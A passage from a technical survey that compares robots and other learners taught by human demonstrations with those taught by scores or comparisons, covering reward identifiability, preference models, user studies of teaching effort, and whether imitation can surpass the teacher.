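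Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, emphasize the demonstrator's memory more. Their policies always predicted 15 actions, and they varied how many the robot carried out before taking a new observation. With human demonstrations, an intermediate number worked best on all four simulated tasks. With a scripted expert that used no more history than the learner had, observing after every action was best or nearly so. On a furniture-assembly task, adding pauses and repeated alignment movements to the script made it better again to carry out several actions between observations.

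Compounding error had a clear effect only when data were scarce. With 100 demonstrations from the memoryless scripted expert, the robot did best when it carried out four actions at a time. From 200 demonstrations upward, the best number of actions to carry out at a time changed little with more data.

Zeng and colleagues also added three rounds of 40 live corrections each. These mainly fixed basic slips, such as missed insertions. When the original demonstrations depended on memory, the robot still sometimes repeated the same alignment movement until time ran out. The corrections also depended on earlier events, so two frames still didn't contain enough information to determine when to move on. A longer history supplied that information. With 1,000 demonstrations and 12 to 20 frames of history, the best policy succeeded 93.2% of the time while carrying out fewer than four actions between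 observations. The best two-frame policy succeeded 90.6% of the time and carried out six.

### Corrections and scores on the same states

The bounds for DAgger and NAIL concern live corrections. They show why it can help to teach a learner in states that it reaches itself. Evaluative feedback shares this advantage because people judge the learner's own attempts, but the bounds don't show that a learner would learn more from a score than from an action in the same state.

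Foster and colleagues constructed a two-step task in which live scores beat live corrections by an arbitrarily large margin. The expert's choices are too complicated to imitate from a few examples, but the learner can use the scores to find a good action without imitating the expert. Adding the same scores to stored demonstrations gives no such advantage. However, the scores in this example are the exact values of every available action, whereas a person pressing a key gives a rough opinion of one action.

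Sriraman and colleagues' experiments allow a more direct comparison of corrections and scores, because a teacher-written token is a correction and the probability of the student's token is a score. With the clean teacher, corrections taught NAIL's student modular addition much faster than scores did. With the noisy teacher, both signals led to perfect accuracy, and mixtures that gave more weight to scores were slightly faster. On the math problems with normal sampling, corrections brought the student to about 40% and scores to slightly less. Neither signal was better throughout. A language model supplied both, so the results may not hold for human teachers.

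## Which signal reveals the goal more fully

A language model can learn to add numbers from corrections or scores without inferring its teacher's goal. The goal matters more when the task changes, because how well a learner adapts then depends on how much of the reward function it can recover from the kind of teaching it receives.

A reward function is partially identifiable if other reward functions fit the data equally well, however much data there is. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behavior optimal, and a controller's gain determines only the ratio of its cost weights. A less obvious cause is potential shaping, which AIRL uses as two terms that cancel. Shaping can turn a reward for reaching the goal into a penalty without changing the best behavior.

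### A penalty for reaching the goal

Suppose a cart runs along a track with three stations, A, B and C. At A and B it can wait or move to the next station, and the episode ends when it reaches C. The owner wants the cart at C, so the true reward is 10 for moving from B to C and 0 for everything else. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to each state, with Φ = 0 where the attempt ends. It then adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. If Φ is 20 at B and 0 at A and C, the rewards change as follows:

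| Step | True reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 20 − 0 = 18 | 18 |
| B to C | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20 | −10 |
| Wait at A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Wait at B | 0 | 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2 | −2 |

The cart now loses 10 points when it arrives at C, but it should still go there as fast as it can. If it goes directly from A, it earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the true reward and 18 − 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the new one. Waiting once at either station reduces the return to 8.1 under both. The bonus for arriving at B always cancels the later penalty for leaving it, so only the potential of the starting state remains. If the cart starts at B, every trip earns 20 points less than before, so the best trip doesn't change.

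Someone who always acts optimally would therefore give the same demonstrations under both reward functions. So would a noisily rational person, whose choices depend only on the differences between the returns of the available options. But a person comparing short clips could reveal which reward function is right. Suppose one clip shows the cart moving from B to C and another shows it waiting at A. The true reward function gives these clips 10 and 0, while the new one gives them −10 and 0, so preferring the first clip counts against the new function.

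### Ranking the sources of data

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, used this kind of reasoning to rank data sources by ambiguity. They treat each source as a function that maps a reward function to the data it would produce in unlimited amounts. Two reward functions are indistinguishable if they produce the same data. One source is less ambiguous than another if it distinguishes every pair of reward functions that the other does, and some more. If each of two sources distinguishes pairs that the other can't, combining them leaves less ambiguity than using either alone.

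The table gives their results for data from a single environment:

| What the person supplies | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the person visits |
| Noisily rational demonstrations | Potential shaping, redistribution among an action's possible outcomes, and rewards for steps that no attempt can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of whole attempts | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and rewards for steps that no attempt can reach |
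| Noisy comparisons of partial attempts | Only rewards for steps that can't happen |

Redistribution arises when an action has more than one possible outcome. Suppose an action leads to either of two places with equal probability, and the rewards are 10 and 0. Changing them to −90 and 100 keeps the average at 5, so a demonstrator would choose the action just as often. But someone comparing the two places would switch from preferring the first to preferring the second.

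With unlimited data, comparisons determine the reward more fully than demonstrations do, and comparisons of short clips determine it more fully than comparisons of whole attempts. This advantage depends on people making mistakes in a known way. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people make fewer mistakes as the difference in return grows, so a researcher can infer the size of the difference from the error rate. Measuring that rate requires asking about the same pair many times, and the inference will be wrong if people's mistakes follow another pattern.

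Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the options. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example where the order isn't enough to tell whether a gamble is worth taking. The gamble has equal chances of paying w and −10, and refusing it pays 0. A person who makes no mistakes in comparing the outcomes prefers winning to refusing and refusing to losing, whether w is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking on average only if w is more than 10.

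Skalse and colleagues found that, except with error-free comparisons, the remaining ambiguity is usually harmless if the learner only has to find the best policy in the same environment. Even optimal demonstrations, which are among the most ambiguous sources, are enough to find that policy. The ambiguity matters more when predicting how people would respond to a change, such as the lower car tax in the Danish study.

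### When the environment changes

Suppose the track now slopes, so that a cart waiting at B rolls back to A. The cart should still go straight to C under the true reward. But the shaped rewards in the table give it 18 points for moving to B and take away 2 for waiting there, after which it rolls back and can start again. This loop is worth about 85 points after discounting, compared with 9 for going to C, so the cart never gets there.

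The loop yields a gain because the learned reward for waiting at B is −2 regardless of the next state. If the reward also depended on the next state, the shaping term for rolling back to A would be 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20. The loop would then yield no gain, so potential shaping would be harmless in the new environment too.

But a reward that depends on the next state can be redistributed. If the chances of the two outcomes in the earlier example change from 50:50 to 60:40, the average becomes 6 under the true rewards but −14 under the redistributed rewards of −90 and 100. Skalse and colleagues proved that if redistribution doesn't change the data from a source, the average reward those data imply for an action could be anything wherever the new environment has different transition probabilities. This applies to both optimal and noisily rational demonstrations.

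Demonstrations from more than one environment can remove much of this ambiguity. If a person also demonstrates on the sloping track, the cart's learner sees them go to C instead of looping between A and B, which rules out the shaped table. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) cite earlier proofs that two sufficiently different environments can be enough. They consider rewards that depend on the state and action, and ask which environments a learner should choose when demonstrations are hard to collect but a robot's surroundings are easy to change.

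The program first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn, until its estimate of the reward is reliable. It then repeatedly picks the environment where a new demonstration should add the most information. In experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that transferred equally well. Its guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is noisily rational to a known degree. If the model of the expert is wrong, the error bound grows in proportion to how suboptimal the expert is.

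### Demonstrations and comparisons as choices

The ranking for unlimited data doesn't show which signal is more useful when a person can supply only a few examples. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, make the two easier to compare by treating both as noisily rational choices. If a person chooses c from a set of options C, the probability of that choice is

P(c) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))),

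where the sum covers every option c′ in C, ψ translates an option into robot behavior, r gives the return of that behavior, and β measures how reliably the person chooses. A comparison is a choice between the two trajectories on the screen. A demonstration is a choice from all the trajectories the person could have performed.

The larger set of options explains why one demonstration can carry more information. Suppose a robot has to cross a room, and its reward function has weights for walking on the rug, getting the rug dirty and reaching the goal. The robot shows the person two routes to the goal, one of which crosses the rug. The person's choice shows whether they mind the robot using the rug, but not how much they value reaching the goal. If the person instead demonstrates a route around the rug, they also pass over routes that miss the goal and routes that just touch the rug, so the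 robot can rule out more combinations of weights.

If every possible reward function has a different best route, one perfect demonstration identifies the correct reward function, while one comparison provides at most one bit of information. But if two reward functions have the same best route for a trip and differ only in how they rank the other routes, perfect demonstrations of that trip can't distinguish them, though a single comparison between two of the other routes can.

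Jeon and colleagues found this pattern in simulated grids of 25 by 25 cells, where the reward depended on the cells' colors. A program chose ten questions, each time requesting the signal predicted to narrow down the reward the most. Demonstrations were best early on but soon added little. Comparisons were slower but eventually gave a more precise estimate. Using both led to better behavior in new grids than demonstrations alone, and took fewer questions than comparisons alone. The simulated teacher never made mistakes, and the program was given the exact set of routes the teacher was choosing from.

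The robot has to guess which options a real demonstrator considered. If a driver doesn't know about a new bypass, a robot that counts it among the driver's options will infer that the driver dislikes it. A comparison avoids this problem because both options are on the screen.

The same formula can describe other signals. A person who turns the robot off chooses stopping over what it was about to do. If they could have corrected the robot's route but turned it off instead, they may be indicating that stopping was better than any correction. In a small simulation, Jeon and colleagues found that accounting for this choice of signal ruled out more reward functions.

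### Ranking bad attempts

Comparisons can involve any behavior, so the attempts don't have to be good. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) tested how much a learner could infer from ranked attempts that were essentially random. Their method, Bayesian REX, applies the Bradley-Terry model to ranked trajectories and samples many reward functions that fit the ranking. It doesn't have to solve a reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward, unlike Bayesian IRL, the method they compared it with.

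The test used 100 random grids of 6 by 6 cells, with four features that affected the reward. The table shows how much return the resulting policies lost, on average, compared with the best possible policy:

| Method and data | 2 trajectories | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL, optimal demonstrations | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian REX, ranked random attempts | 1.779 | 0.421 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
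| Bayesian REX, optimal demonstrations ranked above random attempts | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Bayesian IRL, random attempts as demonstrations | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |

With two or five trajectories, optimal demonstrations were far more informative. With ten or more, ranked random attempts were just as good. The rankings were essential, since Bayesian IRL learned almost nothing useful when it treated the random attempts as demonstrations. Variety in the comparisons also mattered. When the program learned only that optimal behavior beats random behavior, the loss stayed at 0.034 however many demonstrations it had, perhaps because such comparisons give little information about the relative importance of the features.

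Equal numbers of trajectories don't mean equal work for a teacher. Ranking 10 attempts can take at least 22 pairwise judgments, and ranking 30 can take at least 108. The rankings in this test also came from the true reward, so they contained no human errors.

Brown and colleagues found that ranking demonstrations of Atari games can leave the goal dangerously ambiguous. Better players of Beam Rider also tend to survive longer, so a reward function that gives a small reward for every step can fit a ranking of their games. Averaged over the sampled reward functions, the predicted return was 102.5 for a policy that did nothing and 57.6 for the best of four partly trained policies, but their true average scores were 0 and about 2,587. Predictions for the policy that did nothing varied widely, and the lowest 5% were −1,557 or worse, so a program that checked the worst predictions could have detected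 the risk. In Breakout, ranking two more games, including one played by a policy that never released the ball, lowered that policy's predicted return from 41.2 to −5.0.

### Separating goals from mistakes

All these methods assume some connection between what people want and what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer can infer without that assumption. The paper describes a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases. Any pair (p, R) with p(R) = π fits the observed policy π.

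Suppose a driver always takes the main road. They may be perfectly rational and want to take it. They may want to avoid it but always choose the worst option for their own goals. Or they may take it out of habit, whatever they want. For any reward function, some planner would produce this behavior.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. All three explanations of the driver need little more than a description of the driver's policy, so they are close to the shortest possible. A realistic explanation is longer because it has to include details of human bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if someone finds such an explanation, reversing the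 signs of both the planner and the reward fits equally well and barely lengthens the program.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the absurd explanations are nearly as short as any other, given a reasonable programming language. They only conjectured that realistic explanations are longer, citing the complexity of human biases and the long failure to find a simple theory of rationality.

Watching people in more environments doesn't solve this problem, because it remains even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Villin and colleagues can use several environments to recover a reward because they assume a particular planner.

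A more promising reply is to add assumptions about people. We routinely infer what others want and when they have made a mistake, and we often agree with one another's judgments. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share "normative assumptions" that we can't have learned from observation alone. A programmer could give a learner some of the same assumptions, such as that people can plan only a few steps ahead.

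In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained several policies on one shared reward, each adding up rewards over a different number of steps, and let the mixture of policies depend on the situation. On new episodes, their model correctly predicted 64.7% of people's actions in a simulated street-crossing task, compared with 54.9% for AIRL, and 71.8% in a highway task, compared with 62.9%. The reward it learned was consistent with AIRL's, so these gains are evidence that it modeled people's planning better, not that it found different goals.

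Another way to identify the goal is to look inside the decision-maker. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls his bet, but his confidence suggests that his hand may be even stronger. Her call could mean that she wants to win money and is relying on the odds, or that she wants Bob to win and is relying on his confidence. If Alice were a computer program, we might be able to tell from its code which calculation led to the call, but only if we knew what its variables stood for. We would face the same difficulty with a human brain.

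### When the teacher is still learning

Even a sensible demonstrator may act differently at first than they do later, because they are still learning what works or what they like. Someone choosing films might try several genres before settling on thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a person without seeing the rewards they receive.

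If we know only that the person's average shortfall per choice eventually disappears, we can learn which option is best. If we always predict that the person's latest choice is the best one, our total loss stays close to the person's own. But no method can guarantee a good estimate of the other options' rewards. For example, once the person watches only thrillers, we can't tell whether comedies are nearly as good or much worse.

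The observer can learn more if the person's beliefs about the rewards grow more accurate and their choices become noisily rational. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an observer can then estimate the rewards from the frequencies of all past choices, if it knows β and the sum of the rewards. The early, poorly informed choices gradually lose their influence on the estimate. The result also requires the person to remain inconsistent in a known way, because someone who stops making mistakes no longer reveals how much worse the alternatives are.

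### Total reward or regret?

Asking people to judge behavior avoids some assumptions about demonstrators, but the learner still needs a model of how the judge decides. Most methods assume that people compare clips by the total reward in each.

Suppose a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches its goal, and two clips both start with the robot five steps away. It takes two steps toward the goal in one clip and two steps away from it in the other. Both clips total −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each half the time. Most people would presumably prefer the clip where the robot makes progress.

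Knox and colleagues propose that people compare *regret*, or how much worse the behavior is than the best possible. When actions have predictable results and there is no discounting, the regret of a clip is

V\*(start) − (total reward in the clip + V\*(end)),

where V\* is the highest return available from a state. The robot that moves toward the goal ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The robot that moves away ends seven steps from the goal, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If people choose noisily according to regret, they prefer the robot that makes progress 98% of the time.

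A learner that mistakes regret for total reward can still find the best behavior in the same environment. A step's negative regret is r + V\*(s′) − V\*(s), which is the true reward plus a shaping term whose potential is V\*. The learner may therefore recover a shaped reward that works in this environment but fails when the environment changes, as with the sloping track.

Even if people do compare total rewards, comparing clips of equal length can't show whether a constant has been added to the reward at every step. Changing the reward from −1 to +1 per step raises each two-step clip's total by four, so preferences stay the same. But the robot should now avoid the goal to keep collecting points. Skalse and colleagues' stronger result for partial attempts allows comparisons between clips of different lengths, which would reveal the change. Many researchers instead make every attempt last the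 same number of steps, so the constant can't affect which policy is best.

Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the best policies, even when people make no mistakes. They then collected preferences from online participants in a simulated delivery task. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the total-reward model, and the rewards learned with it produced behavior closer to people's preferences.

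The regret model assumes that people can recognize the best behavior when they see it, which is less likely when they don't know the task well. It also assumes that they judge decisions separately from luck. Someone comparing total rewards would favor a clip of a person buying a winning lottery ticket, while someone comparing regret would consider the purchase a mistake. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or interface design can influence which they choose.

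## How the two compare when people do the teaching

With unlimited data, comparisons determine a reward function more fully than demonstrations do, but real teachers have limited time, get tired and may never have used the controls before. To find out which method works better in practice, researchers can have the same people teach the same task both ways. Knox and colleagues did this in 2011 with the students who taught Cart Pole, and they knew of no earlier study that focused on comparing such teaching methods.

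### Sixteen students and two small tasks

The 16 undergraduates were taking their first computer science course. Each taught Cart Pole and then Mountain Car, and a simulated coin toss determined whether they began with demonstration or feedback. They practiced each method before the recorded session. Three students didn't finish Mountain Car, which left 13.

Neither learner received any reward from the task itself. Both used the same kind of model, which looked up similar recorded examples, so a difference in results couldn't come from one method having a more powerful model.

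The researchers measured how well the learner performed during teaching, which matters if failures have serious consequences, and how well it performed alone. For the second measure, they froze its policy after each attempt and ran it 1,000 times without a teacher. Demonstration did better on both measures in both tasks.

Knox and colleagues had listed in advance the strengths they expected of each method, but the study tested only some of them:

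| Method | Expected advantage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Better learning, because the teacher supplies the action | Supported in both tasks |
| Demonstration | Fewer early failures, because the teacher is in control | Unclear, because demonstration did better throughout |
| Demonstration | Controls familiar from video games | No separate test |
| Feedback | The same keys for every task, even one too complex to control by hand | No test |
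| Feedback | Less need for expertise in the task | No direct test, but the researchers came to doubt it |
| Feedback | Less mental effort | No measurement |
| Feedback | The teacher sees what the learner has learned | Supported in Mountain Car only |

The doubt about expertise arose because steering a cart also teaches a beginner how the task works. Someone who only presses approval keys has to work out a good strategy while watching a learner that doesn't have one either. The researchers suggested that people perform a new task themselves, or watch someone do it well, before they judge a learner's attempts.

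The last advantage matters because a demonstrator sees their own performance and not the learner's. In Mountain Car, the cloned policies did much worse than the demonstrations they came from, so a demonstrator could drive well without realizing that the learner was doing badly. Policies trained by feedback did about as well alone as during teaching. In Cart Pole, the gap between performance during teaching and performance alone was similar in size for both methods, but the policies trained by feedback did better alone than during teaching.

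### Why the researchers declined to name a winner

The sample was too small for the researchers to consider statistical significance. Coin tosses also put feedback first for 14 of the 16 students in Cart Pole and nine of the 13 in Mountain Car, so most students gave feedback while still getting used to the task and demonstrated once they knew it. When the researchers compared only the sessions in which each method came second, the difference almost disappeared. In Cart Pole, however, that comparison included feedback from only two students and demonstrations from 14.

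The researchers also changed the instructions after 11 students had finished, telling the last five to give feedback often. TAMER's results improved in both tasks, but so did the results of demonstration, to which the advice didn't apply. The last five students may simply have been better teachers.

In an earlier Mountain Car experiment with TAMER, the researchers had prepared people more thoroughly and announced high scores to encourage competition. Performance during teaching was then much closer to the demonstrators', though still lower. Knox and colleagues concluded that it would be naive to call either method superior, and that people need more preparation to give feedback than to demonstrate. They planned to look for conditions where the two methods perform almost equally, so that changing one factor, such as practice time, would show which method that factor favors.

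### Ten minutes with a humanoid robot

A year later, Suay, Toris and Chernova published a comparison that used a real robot. Suay (2016) also describes the comparison in a thesis. The 31 participants were aged 18 to 35, and only six considered themselves expert roboticists. They taught Nao, a small humanoid robot, to clear crawling toy bugs from a table. Nao could sweep a bug toward the middle with a brush, pick one up with a magnet, or wait. The right choice depended on where the nearest bug was.

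Everyone had ten minutes with each of three methods:

- In interactive reinforcement learning, the person clicked to reward or punish the last action, and could also narrow the choices for the next one.
- With behavior networks, the person moved the robot's arms through the task, and a program inferred which behaviors had to come before which.
- In confidence-based autonomy, the robot requested an action when it was unsure, and the person could correct an action it had just chosen.

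Participants taught sweeping and picking up most accurately with confidence-based autonomy. With interactive reinforcement learning, even the best robots learned the right action for only about 22% of positions. No one managed to teach the sweep with behavior networks. These networks did best at waiting, but only because the robot waited whenever nothing triggered another behavior. A robot that never moved would have been right in 77% of positions, so overall accuracy was a poor measure of success. Participants seemed to judge the robot by how many bugs it picked up.

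Showing actions again worked better than scoring them, but the difference may be partly due to the learning programs. The reward learner divided the camera image into 100 separate cells, so it had 300 combinations of cell and action to try. A sweep took about five seconds and a pick-up about nine. At an average of five seconds, the robot could try only 120 actions in ten minutes. Confidence-based autonomy fitted smooth regions to its examples, so the robot could also apply each example to nearby positions. Rewards might have worked much better with a program that generalized in the same way.

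Participants rated confidence-based autonomy as easy to use, and many liked giving direct commands, but they sometimes made corrections too late, so the program attached the corrections to the wrong state. Participants also liked moving the robot's arms, but the resulting behavior often confused them. The assumptions about people in interactive reinforcement learning were the most accurate, since participants did reward correct actions and punish wrong ones. Some gave up or changed their strategy when they saw no improvement.

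The researchers themselves could teach the task by all three methods within ten minutes. They needed less than one minute with behavior networks, the method with which every participant had failed. A method's ranking can therefore depend on whether its teachers know how the program works.

### What judging saves in effort

Recent studies measure the teacher's experience more carefully. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons found that mental load and ease of use differ significantly between types of teaching. Researchers usually measure load with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own effort, frustration and performance.

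Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, used it to compare 12 people who answered comparison questions about a robot arm with 12 others who had guided an arm by hand. The second group came from an earlier study by the same researchers, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026). Lower scores mean less work:

| | Comparisons | Demonstrations by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 |
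| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 |

Physical demand accounts for about two-thirds of the overall difference and is the only one of the three differences that was statistically significant. Metz and colleagues expect demonstrations to be among the most mentally demanding kinds of feedback. These results don't confirm that, but a study with 12 people in each group could easily miss a moderate difference. Workloads were also generally low in the earlier study, perhaps because no one was under time pressure.

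The size of the gap probably depends on how people demonstrate. In *DexDirect* (2026), people who moved a robot arm directly reported a workload of 2.01, compared with 3.08 and 3.81 for two other control systems. Most of the reduction was in mental effort, because they no longer had to translate their own movements into the robot's. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), 12 students needed less practice to guide an arm by hand than to control it remotely. Judging might therefore have a larger advantage over remote control than it had over guiding by hand.

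How a program presents its questions also matters. Merker and colleagues asked each participant some questions with advice on which aspect of the movement to focus on, such as the arm's distance from a person, and other questions without advice. With the advice, participants reported a lower workload and the robot learned a better reward function. The advice was always correct in this experiment, whereas a robot would have to work out which aspect it was uncertain about.

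### Counting a person's minutes

The number of answers people give is a poor measure of the time they spend. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) timed two kinds of judgment in a car-racing game. Labeling a single moment as good, neutral or unsafe took 1.66 seconds on average, while comparing two clips took 7.09. The best result with labels required 2,205 labels and the best with comparisons required 500 comparisons, but both took about an hour. After the first 20 minutes, comparisons produced considerably better driving than labels for the same amount of time. These times came mainly from one person, and they don't show how long demonstrations would take.

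Teaching can also take time beyond answering questions. With an older method that generated its own clips, the person spent about 102 minutes labeling and another 242 waiting for the computer. Kazantzidis and colleagues avoided the wait by having the person drive for five minutes in a learned simulator and cutting the clips from that drive. But they first recorded 600 games to build the simulator. They treat these as data a user would already have, and a user who didn't would need to count the time spent recording them.

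*Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) gives a more complete measure of teaching time for demonstrations. It counts the time from the start of training until a person has given ten successful demonstrations, including time spent on failed ones. It also measures workload and the robot's final success rate. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) records mental demand, effort and frustration too, but for guiding by hand, joystick and gestures, which are all ways of demonstrating. None of these recent studies measures teaching time, mental effort and final performance for both demonstrations and judgments.

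### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A fair experiment could give every teacher one hour to cover instructions, practice, teaching and waiting, with half of them starting with demonstrations and half with comparisons. Asking each teacher for ten demonstrations or ten comparisons would be unfair, because a demonstration may take minutes and a comparison seconds.

A fair comparison also requires teachers with comparable skill in the method they use. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, had 20 beginners teach a small robot arm to reach a target by rating eight of its movements with a slider. Half of them first trained with the ideal rating displayed next to their own. One training example was a large movement that reached the target. A beginner would probably approve of it, but it deserved the lowest rating because the reward function penalized large movements.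 The guidance improved the robot's learning by 89% on the skill used in training and by 70% on another skill. An experimenter who tested only the untrained group could blame the feedback method for a problem that a short course would largely fix.

The two methods cannot have identical interfaces, because a demonstrator needs controls and a judge doesn't. The nearest equivalent is a well-designed interface for each. The learning programs can be more alike, and should have similar models and computing time. Either both or neither should receive the task's own reward.

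*Learning to Cooperate with Human Evaluative Feedback and Demonstrations* shows how much the last two conditions matter. Verma and Acar trained two programs to shoot down spaceships together in a video game, and a volunteer pressed a key when the programs cooperated. This feedback helped more than demonstrations did, the opposite of the 2011 result. But the programs also received the game's points, so the volunteer didn't have to teach them the whole task. Verma and Acar only added the demonstrations to the programs' stored experience, and training the programs to imitate them first might have helped more.

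The comparison should also account for failures during teaching. In the racing game, a standard reinforcement learning program spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass before it drove well. In a simulation, these failures have no consequences. But if a real robot fails 30 times and someone needs a minute to reset the scene each time, the resets add half an hour to the time spent judging its attempts. A method based on judgments can avoid this extra time, since Kazantzidis and colleagues kept their learners off the real track until training was over.

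The result of a comparison may apply only to one stage of learning. Mehta and Losey (2024), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human–Robot Interaction*, argue that demonstrations convey the outline of a task, corrections refine particular movements, and rankings show which attempts went better. Demonstrations will therefore tend to do better in experiments that start with an untrained robot, while judgments such as rankings may do better when the robot is already competent.

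### When the teacher is a program

Many comparisons avoid these difficulties by simulating the teacher, as the tests of LEOPARD did. Kazantzidis and colleagues note that researchers often generate judgments from a game's true reward. In *CueLearner* (2025), programs supplied both the demonstrations and the feedback in all but the final real-world test, because using people for so many experiments would have been impractical. Simulated teachers don't get tired or need practice, so these experiments can show how much a learner gains from each label but not how much work a person would have to do to provide it.

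Replacing programmed judgments with human ones sometimes changes the results little. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for one method using both kinds of judgment on seven datasets. The average score was 78.6 with programmed judgments and 75.5 with human ones. On one dataset of recordings of a simulated walker, however, the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8.

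This test covers only judgments. The same test for demonstrations would require people to move the walker's joints well enough to keep it upright, which few could do. Experiments with simulated teachers may therefore overstate how well people can teach by demonstration more than how well they can teach by judgment, because a program can demonstrate tasks that people can judge but not perform.

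## Whether a learner can surpass its teacher

If a demonstrator can't keep a simulated walker upright, a learner that copies the demonstrations faithfully will fall over too. Imitation learning generally isn't designed to outperform the expert, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out, but there are a few ways a learner that copies can still do so.

### What copying can improve

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved one version of the limit in *Transcendence*. If a policy perfectly clones a mixture of demonstrators and samples each action from the probabilities it has learned, its expected reward is the average of theirs, so it can't exceed the best demonstrator's.

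A learner can surpass its teacher by always taking its most probable action. Suppose a chess player finds the best move 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of ten other moves at random. A learner that samples from the cloned probabilities also finds the best move 60% of the time. If it always takes the most probable move instead, it finds the best one every time, because each of the others has a probability of only 4%. With many demonstrators, this works like a majority vote, so if 60% of players make the same mistake, the learner will make it every time.

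To test whether a learner can surpass its teacher, Zhang and colleagues trained language models on human chess games, limiting each model's data to players below a certain rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500 when they nearly always chose the most probable move. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them, which the researchers link to less variety in its data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds that a model can also combine the knowledge of experts with different specialties, but its framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

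Copying can also produce a faster robot. People tend to demonstrate slowly to avoid mistakes, so *VOLT* (Ramirez Sanchez, Evans and colleagues, 2026) removes some of the recorded steps before training. Because speeding up whole demonstrations lowered the success rate, the method uses a vision-and-language model to find the parts that need precision and leaves those at the original speed. The resulting robots were up to 2.57 times as fast as robots trained on the original recordings, with similar success rates. The preference for speed came from the engineers, since the recordings contained no evidence that faster was better.

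Behavior cloning does not train a learner to prefer actions that are missing from its demonstrations. If every chess player in the demonstrations overlooks a winning sacrifice, the cloned policy gives that move a low probability, and never plays it if it always chooses the most probable move.

### Knowing which features are good

Inferring a reward doesn't necessarily let a learner surpass its teacher. Syed and Schapire pointed out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that, under Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, a learner that matches the expert's feature totals will perform close to the expert's level, whether the expert is good or bad.

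Syed and Schapire removed the upper limit by assuming that the programmer knows which features are good, though not how much each one matters. In driving, speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road are all good. The reward weights w are then non-negative, and Syed and Schapire scale them to add up to 1. The learner looks for a policy π that solves

max_π min_w [w·μ(π) − w·μ(expert)],

where μ again contains the feature totals. The worst weights for the learner put everything on the feature where its lead over the expert is smallest, so the learner maximizes its smallest lead. If the expert's totals are 6 and 3, a policy with totals of 8 and 4 is better whatever the weights are. The smallest lead need never be negative, since the learner could always match the expert.

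In a driving simulation, one expert drove fast and ignored collisions. Feature matching reproduced the expert's 1.1 collisions per second, while the new algorithm drove just as fast with 0.5. A second expert drove slowly and tried to hit other cars and leave the road. The new algorithm drove at medium speed and did neither. It behaved the same way without an expert, so the improvement over this expert came from the programmer's knowledge of the features.

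A programmer who doesn't know whether a feature is good can include both the feature and its negative. But if every feature is paired with its negative, any lead the learner has over the expert on one feature becomes an equal deficit on its pair. The learner's smallest lead across all the features then can't be greater than zero, and the learner goes back to mimicking the expert.

### T-REX: extrapolating from a ranking

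A ranking of the demonstrations can show the learner which features are good. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used this in a method called T-REX:

1. Someone ranks the demonstrations from worst to best.
2. A program cuts them into clips and fits a neural network, using the Bradley-Terry model, so that clips from better demonstrations tend to get higher total reward.
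3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on this reward.

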